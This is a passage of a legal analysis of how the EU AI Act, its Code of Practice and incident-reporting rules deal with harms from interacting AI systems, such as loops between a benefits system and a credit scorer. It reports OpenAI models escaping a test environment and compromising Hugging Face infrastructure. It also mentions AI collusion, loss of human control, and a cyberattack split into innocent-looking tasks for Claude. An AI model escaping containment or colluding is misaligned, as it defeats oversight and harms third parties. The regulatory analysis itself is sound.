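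### What deployers must do

Deployers often know more than providers about which systems interact in practice. Article 26 requires them to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, keep its logs and monitor how it runs. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on the market. This duty applies even if the system has not malfunctioned, so a benefits officer who noticed that routine pauses were pushing people into debt would have somewhere to report it, and the office would have to act on the report.

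But someone has to notice the problem first. Deployers monitor a system according to the provider's instructions, so if the provider missed the loop, the instructions will not tell the office to watch for it. Nugteren adds that deployers buying an agent have no standard way to specify how it should coordinate with their existing automated systems or what it should log, and no standard way to check these things later.

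Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using a system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The office and the bank would each have to describe its own process, the people affected and the likely harms. The office could list a wrongful pause as the danger to a claimant, and the bank could list an unfair score as the danger to the same person, without either assessment mentioning the loop. Gardhouse criticises Article 27 on other grounds, arguing that it leaves out many uses with serious consequences, such as hiring by private employers, and that it requires periodic assessment when agents need continuous monitoring.

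### When a compliant system still presents a risk

Article 82 gives market surveillance authorities a power well suited to interaction harms. If an authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it meets every requirement but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must require the company concerned to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk, and it can set a deadline. In the benefits case, it could order the provider to change how the system treats unpaid bills without showing that the provider broke any rule.

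Article 82 is the strongest answer in the high-risk rules to where a finding goes, but it is a duty to reduce risk that begins only once an authority has reason to suspect a particular system. It does not require anyone to search for loops among systems that comply. The authority must also decide which system presents the risk, when the provider of the benefits system can point to the bank's scoring and the bank's supplier can point to the benefits office's pauses. The two systems may also fall under different authorities, since the Act normally puts financial supervisors in charge of the high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services.

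### Linked modules in the draft guidelines

The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published on 19 May 2026, include a passage that could have changed the unit of assessment. The Commission would treat several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a more complex one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. For example, a recruitment tool might have one module that extracts facts from CVs, another that sorts them and a third that proposes whom to interview. Its provider could not escape the high-risk class by claiming that each module does only a narrow task. The draft explicitly extends this to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if together they serve "an intended high-risk purpose".

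This helps with some harms that involve several companies. If an employer's software supplier builds a hiring system from three other firms' agents, the result is one high-risk system, and its assessment must cover how the agents behave together. But the test depends on the parts sharing an intended purpose, and under the Act a provider sets that purpose. Nobody configured the benefits system and the credit scorer to work together, so they remain two high-risk systems with two assessments. Nugteren also reads the draft as a rule against splitting up a product to evade the high-risk class, which leaves out the collective risks of agents under separate control.

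The software trade association BSA thinks the draft already goes too far. In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), it objects that the maker of a low-risk component could acquire high-risk duties because another company built the component into something else. BSA wants the company that combines the components to be responsible, as Article 25 provides. The objection has some force, because the draft settles how to classify a combined system but gives less detail on who is responsible for which part. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The outcome of this dispute won't affect agents that interact without anyone having combined them, because both sides assume that someone assembled the system.

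The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still describes them as a draft and says the consultation closed on 23 July 2026. The newsletter *Draft high-risk guidelines* (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but the Commission does not appear to have done so by early December.

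### Whether the Act already covers foreseeable interactions

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, think the trouble lies in the Act's design. They call its approach artefact-centric because its rules apply to discrete models and systems, while the risks of agents arise from their deployment in real settings. In their view, the Act depends on three tacit assumptions: that one can draw a boundary around a system when it is deployed, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that clearly separated roles can carry the responsibility. They also describe a problem of many hands, in which several organisations build and run an agent between them, and duties that rely on a provider disclosing what it knows do not fix the split in responsibility.

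Their opening case is an office vending machine that Anthropic had its model Claude run as a small business. An improved version, with a second agent as chief executive, did much better at Anthropic's offices. The same system was then run at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The case shows that good results in one setting can be a poor predictor of results in the next, though it is not an example of harm from interactions between companies' systems, because the losses came from people manipulating an agent.

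Some of the criticism fits the text better than the rest. The criticism that the Act assumes stable risks is hard to reconcile with Article 9, which calls for a continuous process with regular updates. Article 25 also partly addresses the many-hands problem within a single supply chain by requiring written agreements. The criticism is strongest between supply chains, where there are no such agreements.

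Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle. They regard the absence of a legal definition of "agent" as deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems of every design. But they find that providers lack concrete instructions for applying its principles. In early 2026, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the standards were still working drafts. The unsolved problems they list include transparency when an action passes through several parties, and behaviour that drifts while an agent is running. They conclude that if a provider cannot trace a high-risk agent's drift, the agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

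They advise providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This would work rather well for the benefits system, because the inventory would include bank records and someone might ask what else happens at the bank. It works less well for longer loops. In the medicine market, Company A's inventory would show the news its agents read and the pharmacies they order from, but not the link from B's prices to C's posts that closes the loop, because that link involves none of A's connections.

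The best argument against the critics uses the same material to conclude that the Act already covers harms between systems and needs no amendment. Article 9 covers every reasonably foreseeable risk of intended use. Intended use includes context, and companies now sell agents specifically to deal with other companies' systems. Experiments have shown these interactions going wrong, and Article 72(2) requires providers to analyse them. On this reading, a provider of a high-risk agent would breach the Act if its risk file ignored other agents.

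This is a persuasive account of what each provider must do, but its effect depends on how specific foresight has to be. The benefits provider can foresee its particular loop because the loop involves two systems with an obvious connection. In a market with dozens of agents, a provider can foresee only that some loop may form, and a reasonable response is to test against a few simulated partners. The Act requires tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and a system can pass those tests honestly even if its provider guessed wrong about its partners. Every provider of a high-risk system therefore has a duty to look for interaction harms involving its own system, so "no owner" is too strong a description. But no one has to assess the combined behaviour of all the systems unless one company has assembled them.

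### The medicine market under the Act

These rules may not apply to the medicine scare. Annex III's section on essential services covers eligibility for public benefits and services, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls, but not buying, pricing or reporting on medicines. Its infrastructure section covers digital networks, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex I doesn't fit either, because a shopping agent is neither a regulated product of that kind nor a safety component of one. All three systems are probably outside the high-risk class, in which case Articles 9, 15, 26, 27, 72 and 82 place no duty on anyone in the market. If A, B or C built on another company's general-purpose model, that company may have separate duties for the model.

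Even if the Commission added medicine supply to Annex III, part of the loop would lack a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Pharmacies using B's pricing agents would have to monitor them and report risks. Households using A's shopping agents would not, so unless A itself counted as the deployer, nobody would have that duty for the shopping agents.

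Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A general assistant that can shop for medicines and also screen job applicants might then be high-risk, and its provider would have to consider the foreseeable risks of its intended uses, including shopping. Oddly, A's specialised agent, which only shops, would not be high-risk. BSA wants the guidelines to drop the sentence that creates this rule, arguing that it replaces a test of purpose with a test of capability.

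Other laws also apply alongside the Act. Nugteren suggests that competition law may be better suited to cartel-like behaviour between agents. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, is closer to the medicine case. When companies assess whether a consumer product is safe, they must consider how it and other products that people will foreseeably use with it could affect each other. It is debatable whether the companies' agents count as products used together, as it is under the product liability directive.

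## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models

The three agents in the medicine market probably fall outside the high-risk rules, but each may run on a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has placed separate duties on providers of the most capable of these models. These duties do not depend on how people use the model, so it does not matter that Annex III does not list buying medicine.

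The main duty to identify risks is in Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" (quoted from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). The duty covers risks that may stem from developing, selling or using these models. Another company's AI could easily count as a source, so whether the duty covers harms from interactions between systems depends mostly on what "systemic risk" means.

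### Which models the duty covers

One of the two ways a model can come under these rules is to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will (Article 52, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The provider can contest the presumption with evidence that the model's capabilities create no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

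The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The impact criterion could matter for interaction harms, because a fairly modest model might have a large impact if thousands of pharmacies' pricing agents ran on it. But designation would still give duties only to that model's provider, and only for that model.

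### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

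A medicine shortage in several countries would meet the market condition fairly easily, but it fits the value chain condition less well. A value chain runs from the model's provider, through the companies that build on the model, to the people who use their products. Hacker and colleagues describe the kind of spread in the Act's definition as vertical. A flaw in a model passes down the chain into every product built on it. The medicine scare spreads sideways, from A's orders to B's prices to C's posts, across three chains that meet only in the market. This probably does not rule the scare out, since A's model reaches millions of households through A's product, and the extra orders come from those households. But the definition fits a defect that many products inherit much better than it fits a loop between products.

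The condition that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities causes the most trouble. Hacker and colleagues consider three ways to read it:

- The type of risk must be new with the most advanced models. A price spiral would fail this test at once, because two simple bots produced one on Amazon in 2011. So would discrimination and help with cyberattacks, which older models can also cause.
- The level of risk, meaning its probability combined with its severity, must be much higher with the most advanced models. A price spiral would then count if advanced agents made it much likelier or more damaging.
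- The capability behind the risk must be present in the most advanced models, even if ordinary models have it too. Writing text would be enough, so almost any harm from agents could count.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the test of a higher risk level prevails. That test fits the Act's definition of risk, and the AI Office's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models.

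On that reading, someone has to show that interaction harms get worse as models improve, and the evidence so far is mixed. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, the most capable model had a far wider gap between a team and a single agent than Sonnet 4.6 did on the sepsis task, but it had the smallest gap on the news task. A provider could therefore argue in good faith that its previous model would have contributed just as much to the medicine scare, so the risk is not systemic and Article 55 does not require it to go further. This argument would hold even if the scare were very harmful, because the test is whether advanced models pose more risk than ordinary ones, not how much risk both pose.

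Legal scholars disagree about how much of this the Act's text settles. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. Christoph Winter, who edits a legal commentary on these rules, told the Institute for Law & AI that many of the most important provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation.

### The assessment, step by step

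Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, the voluntary code of July 2025 by which providers can show that they meet the Act's duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the process for systemic risk in a chapter on safety and security. Following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, and a provider that rejects it must show the Commission another adequate method. A provider that signs the Code agrees to do the following before it releases a model:

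1. **Identify the risks.** The provider lists risks that could stem from its model and be systemic, under the headings of public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It analyses the nature and sources of each, and decides which are systemic. It must also include four risks that the Code specifies.
2. **Build scenarios.** For each systemic risk, the provider describes how the harm might come about.
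3. **Analyse the risks.** The provider gathers outside information, such as incident databases and studies of other models on the market. It tests its own model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Monitoring continues after release.
4. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** The provider compares its results with criteria it has already written down, leaving a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards, and restrict or withhold the model if necessary, then assess the risk again.
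5. **Report.** The provider sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. It must update the report if its reasons for accepting the risks weaken, for instance because companies have started to build the model into different kinds of product.

At every step, the Code refers to risks "stemming from the model". This phrase does not exclude interaction harms, because a harm can stem from a model without stemming from that model alone. The Code's glossary supports this reading, since it defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to the risk "alone or in combination with other factors". The plural "models" in Article 55 is a weaker basis for arguing that the duty covers what several companies' models do together, because the same sentence also has "providers" in the plural, and many providers naturally have many models. But the Code's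 phrase does mean that each provider starts its assessment from its own model, so no one starts from the market as a whole.

It is also hard to decide whether the risk of such harms is acceptable, because providers normally have to define risk tiers by what a model can do. This works for biological weapons, where a tier might describe how much a model could help an amateur, but it is poorly suited to the medicine scare, where A's agents need only the ability to place orders to do damage. The Code lets a provider use other criteria where tiers do not suit the risk, but the provider would have to devise them.

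### Where the Code mentions other AI systems

The Code covers interactions between AI systems in several places. Appendix 1.3.2 lists model propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, that can be sources of systemic risk. They include "colluding" with other AI models or systems, and mis-coordination or conflict with them, the same three kinds of failure that Hammond and colleagues distinguish. Appendix 1.3.3 lists interactions with other AI models or systems as a separate source of risk. Under the Code, the features that can make a risk systemic include the ability to set off chain reactions.

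Gardhouse and colleagues, who criticise the Act in other respects, find that these passages closely match the problems of agents. The passages count against the claim that nobody has a duty to look for harms between systems. A signatory that listed its risks without considering other companies' AI would struggle to explain how it had analysed the sources of those risks.

The Code also mentions a remedy in Measure 5.1, where one of the eight examples of safety mitigations is to develop techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. These could help a good deal in the medicine market, where an outside economist cannot tell which agents are responding to which. But the provider decides which mitigations are appropriate, and it can choose from the other seven kinds instead.

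Being on the list of sources is also much weaker than being on the list of risks. Appendix 1.4 specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs

None of these four risks is an interaction harm, although interaction could contribute to them, as when an attacker splits a cyberattack between several models. The provider must set capability tiers for each of the four and assess them all, even if it thinks its model is harmless. An interaction harm gets the same attention only if the provider identifies it and then accepts that it is systemic. Hacker and colleagues make the same criticism about discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights, which are also missing from the four. They doubt that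 providers and the AI Office will reliably consider risks outside the four.

### Testing a model and testing a population

A provider can, to some extent, measure a model's tendency to collude in its own laboratory. It can put the model in charge of a simulated shop, give it a competitor, tell it to maximise profit and see whether prices stay high. But the test covers only that combination of model, competitor and instructions. A different competitor could change the result, as it did at the German petrol stations.

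The medicine market is an even harder case, because there is no bad tendency to find. The three agents do not collude, and they do not conflict in any way their makers would recognise. The scare would still grow even if all three underlying models got perfect scores on tests for collusion and mis-coordination.

To test a population, the tester varies the mix of systems instead of one system's circumstances. The tester changes which models are present, how many copies there are, what instructions they have and what information each one has. In the experiment with groups of nine agents, only this kind of test could distinguish the good groups from the bad ones.

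The Code goes part of the way towards such tests. It requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, and mentions simulations as a possible method. Tests must also match the setting in which the provider expects people to use the model, including the software and tools around it. A provider that advertises its model for shopping agents would struggle to defend tests in which the agent never dealt with another company's pricing agent. But it could meet the requirement by simulating one or two such agents.

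Even if the leading providers tested all their models together, nearly all the combinations of products built on those models would remain untested. The chairs who drafted the chapter say in a statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they expected these duties to fall on only about 5 to 15 providers. Fifteen providers with one model each would make 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, which companies of that size could probably afford to test. But the systems that interact in the market are products built on these models. A's figure of 0.8 depends on A's instructions and software as well as its model, and another company could build a shopping agent on the same model with a figure of 0.5 or 1.5.

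### What a provider cannot see of a rival's model

A provider can usually rent a rival's current model like any other customer and learn a lot from how it behaves, but finding out why it behaves that way is harder. The Code gives hidden chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, as an example of something third parties cannot see. The provider also cannot access a rival's unreleased models or the instructions B has written for its pricing agents.

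The drafters expected providers to have little visibility into each other's models, as one technical rule shows. A provider can skip some of the work for a new model if the model is at least as safe as an existing "safe reference model", but the provider must have enough insight into the reference model. Samwald and colleagues assume that a provider has this insight into its own models. For other models, they assume it only if the provider has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A company with a closed model is unlikely to give those to a competitor.

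Independent evaluators may be better placed to test models from different companies together. With some exceptions, signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of each model, to its chains of thought if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with access from several companies could put their models into one simulated market and vary the mix. This is probably the best opportunity in the Code for a joint test, but the access is meant to help monitor each provider's own model, and nobody has to run a joint test. The Code's preamble also encourages providers to share evaluation methods and agree to exchange information, but doesn't commit them to either.

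### How outside findings reach a provider

Under Measure 2.1, a provider drawing up its list of risks must take account of relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel, and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. These bodies can send the information to the provider or publish it.

This is a promising answer to where a finding should go. Suppose the Scientific Panel published a simulation in which shopping and pricing agents from different companies turned small scares into shortages. Every signatory would have to consider the result in its next assessment, and none could plausibly call the problem unforeseeable. No provider would have to reveal anything to a rival, because the finding would come from a public body.

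The measure requires the provider to consider information it receives, but it does not require anyone to produce the finding. The provider may also decide that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. In addition, the measure applies only to companies that provide the models. If the simplest fix is to change A's instructions for its shopping agents, notifying A's model provider is an indirect way to get that change made.

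The AI Office could look for interactions itself by comparing the Model Reports, which all signatories send it, normally without redactions. The Code does not require this comparison either. In a July 2025 statement, the chairs warned that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the Office.

### Systemic risk in finance

Hacker and colleagues think the Act is wrong from the start because it looks for systemic risk in the capabilities of a single model. The term comes from finance, where it means the risk that a whole system breaks down, rather than its individual parts. Research on the bank runs of the 1930s showed how local failures spread from one bank to the next, and a definition from after the 2008 crisis described an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. An inspector looking for this kind of risk would study who owes money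 to whom. By contrast, the European Commission describes systemic risks under the Act as large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact.

In place of the Act's definition, Hacker and colleagues propose four levels at which systemic risk can arise. The examples below are theirs.

| Level | Example | Must AI systems affect each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-model | One widely used model has a bias that spreads into hiring, lending and content moderation | No |
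| Multi-model | Financial institutions use similar models, which react alike and make markets more volatile under stress | Sometimes |
| Model-platform | Recommendation algorithms that favour engagement create echo chambers on social media | Sometimes |
| Model-institution | Predictive policing systems build past bias into decisions about where to send officers | No |

Interaction harms have no level of their own. The medicine scare involves several models and the platform where C's agent posts its news. The loop between the benefits office and the bank involves two institutions. A regulator who assessed each level would therefore still need to ask separately which systems respond to which.

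Hacker and colleagues list multi-agent interactions among the risks that the law overlooks. This criticism applies more to the Act than to the Code, which names these interactions as a source of risk. But the Act's definition of systemic risk limits the effect of the Code's wording, because a provider can analyse an interaction carefully and then exclude it as a risk that less capable models also pose.

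Defenders of the Act can reply that it deliberately places the burden on frontier developers. The full assessment is expensive, and a small company with an ordinary model may not have the staff or money for it. The Code's chairs regard the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the definition. They worry that the rules could cover too many companies, since hundreds of models may pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and they want the Commission to limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier.

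Hacker and colleagues largely accept the case for a threshold, agreeing that lawmakers may limit the duties to spare smaller companies, provide a clear line or concentrate enforcement where the danger is greatest. But they object that the Act puts this choice into the definition of systemic risk. One odd result is that a model can stop being a source of systemic risk because a competitor releases a better one, even though the first model and its users have not changed.

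They seem to be right. The cost of assessment is a good reason to burden 15 companies instead of 200, but a weaker reason to let those 15 ignore a serious harm because smaller models can cause it too. The Act could keep its threshold and still make the largest providers assess the interactions in which their models take part. Lowering the threshold would do little for the medicine market, because it would produce 200 separate assessments, each of one model.

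### The model providers behind the medicine market

Suppose that A, B and C each built on a model from a different provider, and that all three models are above the threshold. A's model provider puts public health on its list, as the Code requires, and thinks of medicine shortages. It may decide that the risk is not specific to advanced models and stop there. If it continues, it tests a shopping agent with a simulated pharmacy and finds a bounded response, as A did in its own test. The providers behind B and C do the same with their agents. All three conclude that the risk is acceptable and report to the AI Office.

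An official who had the figures for all three agents could quickly find the loop by multiplying them. But the Model Reports probably would not include those figures, because the figures describe the products that A, B and C built. The Code requires a provider to document how others have integrated its model only as far as the provider knows, and A, B and C do not have to write Model Reports unless they are providers of such models themselves.

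If all three companies used the same model, however, its provider would have a duty to assess the risks from every step in the loop, because each step would be a use of that model. The provider might also have the data to do this, since the Code suggests analysing a model's inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. The harm would still involve three companies' products, but the provider could test them together. A market dominated by a few models is dangerous in other ways, because a single flaw can spread widely, but it makes it more likely that someone can see a whole loop.

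However, B's pricing agents may not need an advanced model, since raising prices when orders rise does not even require a language model. If B uses a small model that the Commission has not designated, Article 55 does not require anyone to assess B's part of the loop, and the providers behind A and C would have to guess how it behaves.

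## Reporting serious incidents that involve several companies

If nobody finds a harmful loop in advance, someone might still recognise it after it has hurt people. Two reporting duties in the AI Act could help. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the AI Office. The three products in the medicine market are probably not high-risk, so the loop between the benefits office and the bank is a better test of Article 73.

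### What providers of high-risk systems must report

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

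Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. It must normally do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, which has seven days to take appropriate measures. The provider must also investigate the incident and its system, and take corrective action.

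These time limits run from when a company becomes aware of the incident. A provider that sees only its own logs may never connect a claimant's illness with a paused payment, and in that case the time limit never starts. Deployers can fill some of this gap, because they must tell the provider immediately when they identify a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

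The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidance, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presented only a draft, on 26 September. After the Omnibus, the web page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

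The start date for incident reporting under Article 73 is also confusing. The official EU text of the Omnibus postpones only three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 73 is not in any of them. But those sections include the rules that make a system high-risk, so Article 73 has nothing to apply to until they take effect. Latvijas Banka accordingly gives the same start dates for incident reporting as for the other high-risk duties, the earliest being 2 December 2027.

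### Reports about general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c), which already applies, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Commission has published a template for these reports and stated that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. This could help with interaction harms, because a company unsure of its part in a harm has less reason to stay silent.

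It is less clear which incidents count. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for models, as the European Commission acknowledges in its draft. The Commission instead refers model providers to the Code of Practice and to separate guidelines.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another case, the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which broke the story, adds that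 the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. If there is doubt about whether companies must report incidents traced to one company's models, there will probably be more when several companies contributed to the harm.

### One hospital stay in three sets of records

Suppose a claimant caught in the loop between the benefits office and the bank depends on an electric breathing aid. With the payments paused and the overdraft gone, the claimant cannot pay the electricity bill. The power company cuts off the supply, and the claimant is hospitalised. Under the Commission's draft, a condition that requires hospitalisation can count as serious harm to health. Suppose also that the benefits system runs on another company's general-purpose model with systemic risk.

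| Company | What its own records show | Who would receive its report |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the benefits system | A pause after unusual bank records, then a suspension after unpaid bills | National market surveillance authority |
| Provider of the credit scorer | A lower score after income stopped | Normally the national financial supervisor |
| Provider of the general-purpose model | Requests to assess bank records | AI Office |

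None of these records contains the whole loop, and perhaps only the hospital and the claimant's family know about the illness. Nugteren describes the same two splits, one between providers that each report from their own logs and the other between the AI Office and national authorities, and concludes that no single authority receives a complete picture.

The Omnibus partly resolves the second split. The AI Office will supervise most systems built by the same company that made the underlying model, and it will receive reports of their serious incidents. It will also receive the reports for high-risk systems built into a very large platform. But the European Union text requires the Office to pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider is based. If the claimant lives in Portugal and the provider is in Ireland, the information goes to the Irish authority, and that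 paragraph of the text doesn't require anyone to send it to Portugal.

Other reporting laws could remove one of the reports. If the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights rules. The bank might qualify if it had built its own credit scorer, because EU financial companies already report major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. It would then not have to report the claimant's hospital stay under Article 73 as harm to health. It probably would not have to report it as a breach of rights either, since the Commission's draft limits those reports to significant interference on a large scale.

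### Whether working systems can cause an incident

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft guidance assumes one system, one occurrence and a simple chain of cause and effect. They made the same case in a submission to the Commission's consultation. They want the guidance to recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from interactions between systems, and that harm can build up over many events.

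The draft's test for causation is broader than this criticism suggests. It treats an incident as a cause if the harm in its concrete form would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it, and several systems can meet that test at once. Without the pause, the claimant would have had the money for the electricity bill, and without the lower credit score, the overdraft would have covered it. The draft also accepts indirect causes, such as a wrong analysis of a scan that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis.

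The test works less well when there are more causes than were needed to produce the harm. If two news agents each raised enough alarm to keep the medicine scare growing, removing either one alone would not have prevented a shortage. Each company could then deny that its agent was a cause, though an authority might reply that the shortage would have been smaller or come later without that agent.

The word "incident" is a bigger obstacle. The Act does not define it. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as well as the provider's documentation states. The examples of indirect causation all begin with a system that makes an error or discriminates. The benefits system did neither, so its provider could argue that there was no incident to report. However, the draft lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an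 example of an incident or malfunction, and Fernández Ashman and colleagues want to extend that phrase to interactions.

One of the draft's footnotes already contains a better definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or "series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of "one or more AI systems" leads to harm. This covers harm involving several systems, gradual harm and harm from systems that work as intended. The draft's main text shortens it to an event involving "an AI system". The European Commission says it wants to align with the OECD wherever possible. Since the Act leaves "incident" undefined, the final guidance could probably adopt much of the fuller wording without a change in the law.

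Even so, the fuller wording would not make the best-known examples reportable. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite German fuel prices and the 2010 flash crash, but Annex III does not list fuel pricing or share trading, and higher petrol prices are not obviously one of the four harms. They also cite a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude. That attack shows how many small steps can add up to harm, but it involved only one company's model. It fits better under Article 55(1)(c), which the draft guidance does not cover.

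### Reports from outsiders

Someone outside the companies may be the first to see the loop. A debt adviser who meets ten claimants in a month, each with a letter from the benefits office and another from the bank, has evidence that neither provider holds. Nugteren makes the general point that correlated behaviour across providers, cumulative effects on particular groups and market-wide effects are often easier to see from outside.

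Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the draft gives users, researchers, civil society groups and whistleblowers no structured way to report what they see. The draft does lack one, but Article 85 of the Act lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The Omnibus lets the AI Office use its powers in response to such a complaint about a system it supervises, even before it opens a formal investigation.

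A complaint has to allege an infringement, which is hard for the debt adviser to do. The adviser knows that claimants are falling into debt, but would need the provider's risk file to know whether the provider had neglected its duty to analyse interactions. Nugteren proposes a separate channel for outsiders to submit substantiated notifications of suspected multi-agent incidents. This would suit the adviser better because it would require evidence of a pattern rather than of a breach.

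Recent incidents support the case for outside reports. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of them only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. None of this research or disclosure depended on a report under Article 73.

### Finding the cause

After an authority receives a report, someone must work out what happened. Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI can do this for teams of language-model agents that have failed at a task. Nugteren reports that the best results were 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent responsible and 14.2% in naming the decisive step. Human experts also found the work hard. They needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the failures, and marked 15% to 30% of cases as uncertain.

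These figures date from 2025, and automated tracing is probably better now because models have improved greatly since then. But the investigators in the experiment had full access to the logs. In a cross-provider investigation, companies may not hand over their logs, and even a more capable model cannot analyse logs it does not have.

Zhang and colleagues also asked a different question, namely which one agent was responsible and which one step was decisive. In the medicine market, any of the three companies could have stopped the scare, so blaming B's pricing agents would be no more correct than blaming A's shopping agents. For a loop, it is more useful to know which systems responded to which, and how strongly.

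To establish that for the benefits office and the bank, investigators would need time-stamped records from both systems and the versions and settings in use at the time. Ideally, they would also rerun each system with the other's output changed, to see whether the suspension still happened. Article 73 helps preserve some of this evidence. A provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering its system in ways that could affect later findings. The European Commission draft mentions software updates and modified log files as changes to consider.

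That rule protects only the system under investigation. If the credit scorer's provider has not recognised an incident, it can update its product the next day and the loop may disappear. In the medicine market, a small update to B's agents could make the scare fade when investigators later ran all three systems together. The investigators might then wrongly conclude that the systems had never caused it.

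GovAI notes that the EU's regime does not require an independent external investigation. It adds that the voluntary inquiries into incidents such as the Hugging Face breach produced useful lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. A provider's investigation of its own system is similarly limited when part of the cause lies in another company's product.

### Joining the partial reports

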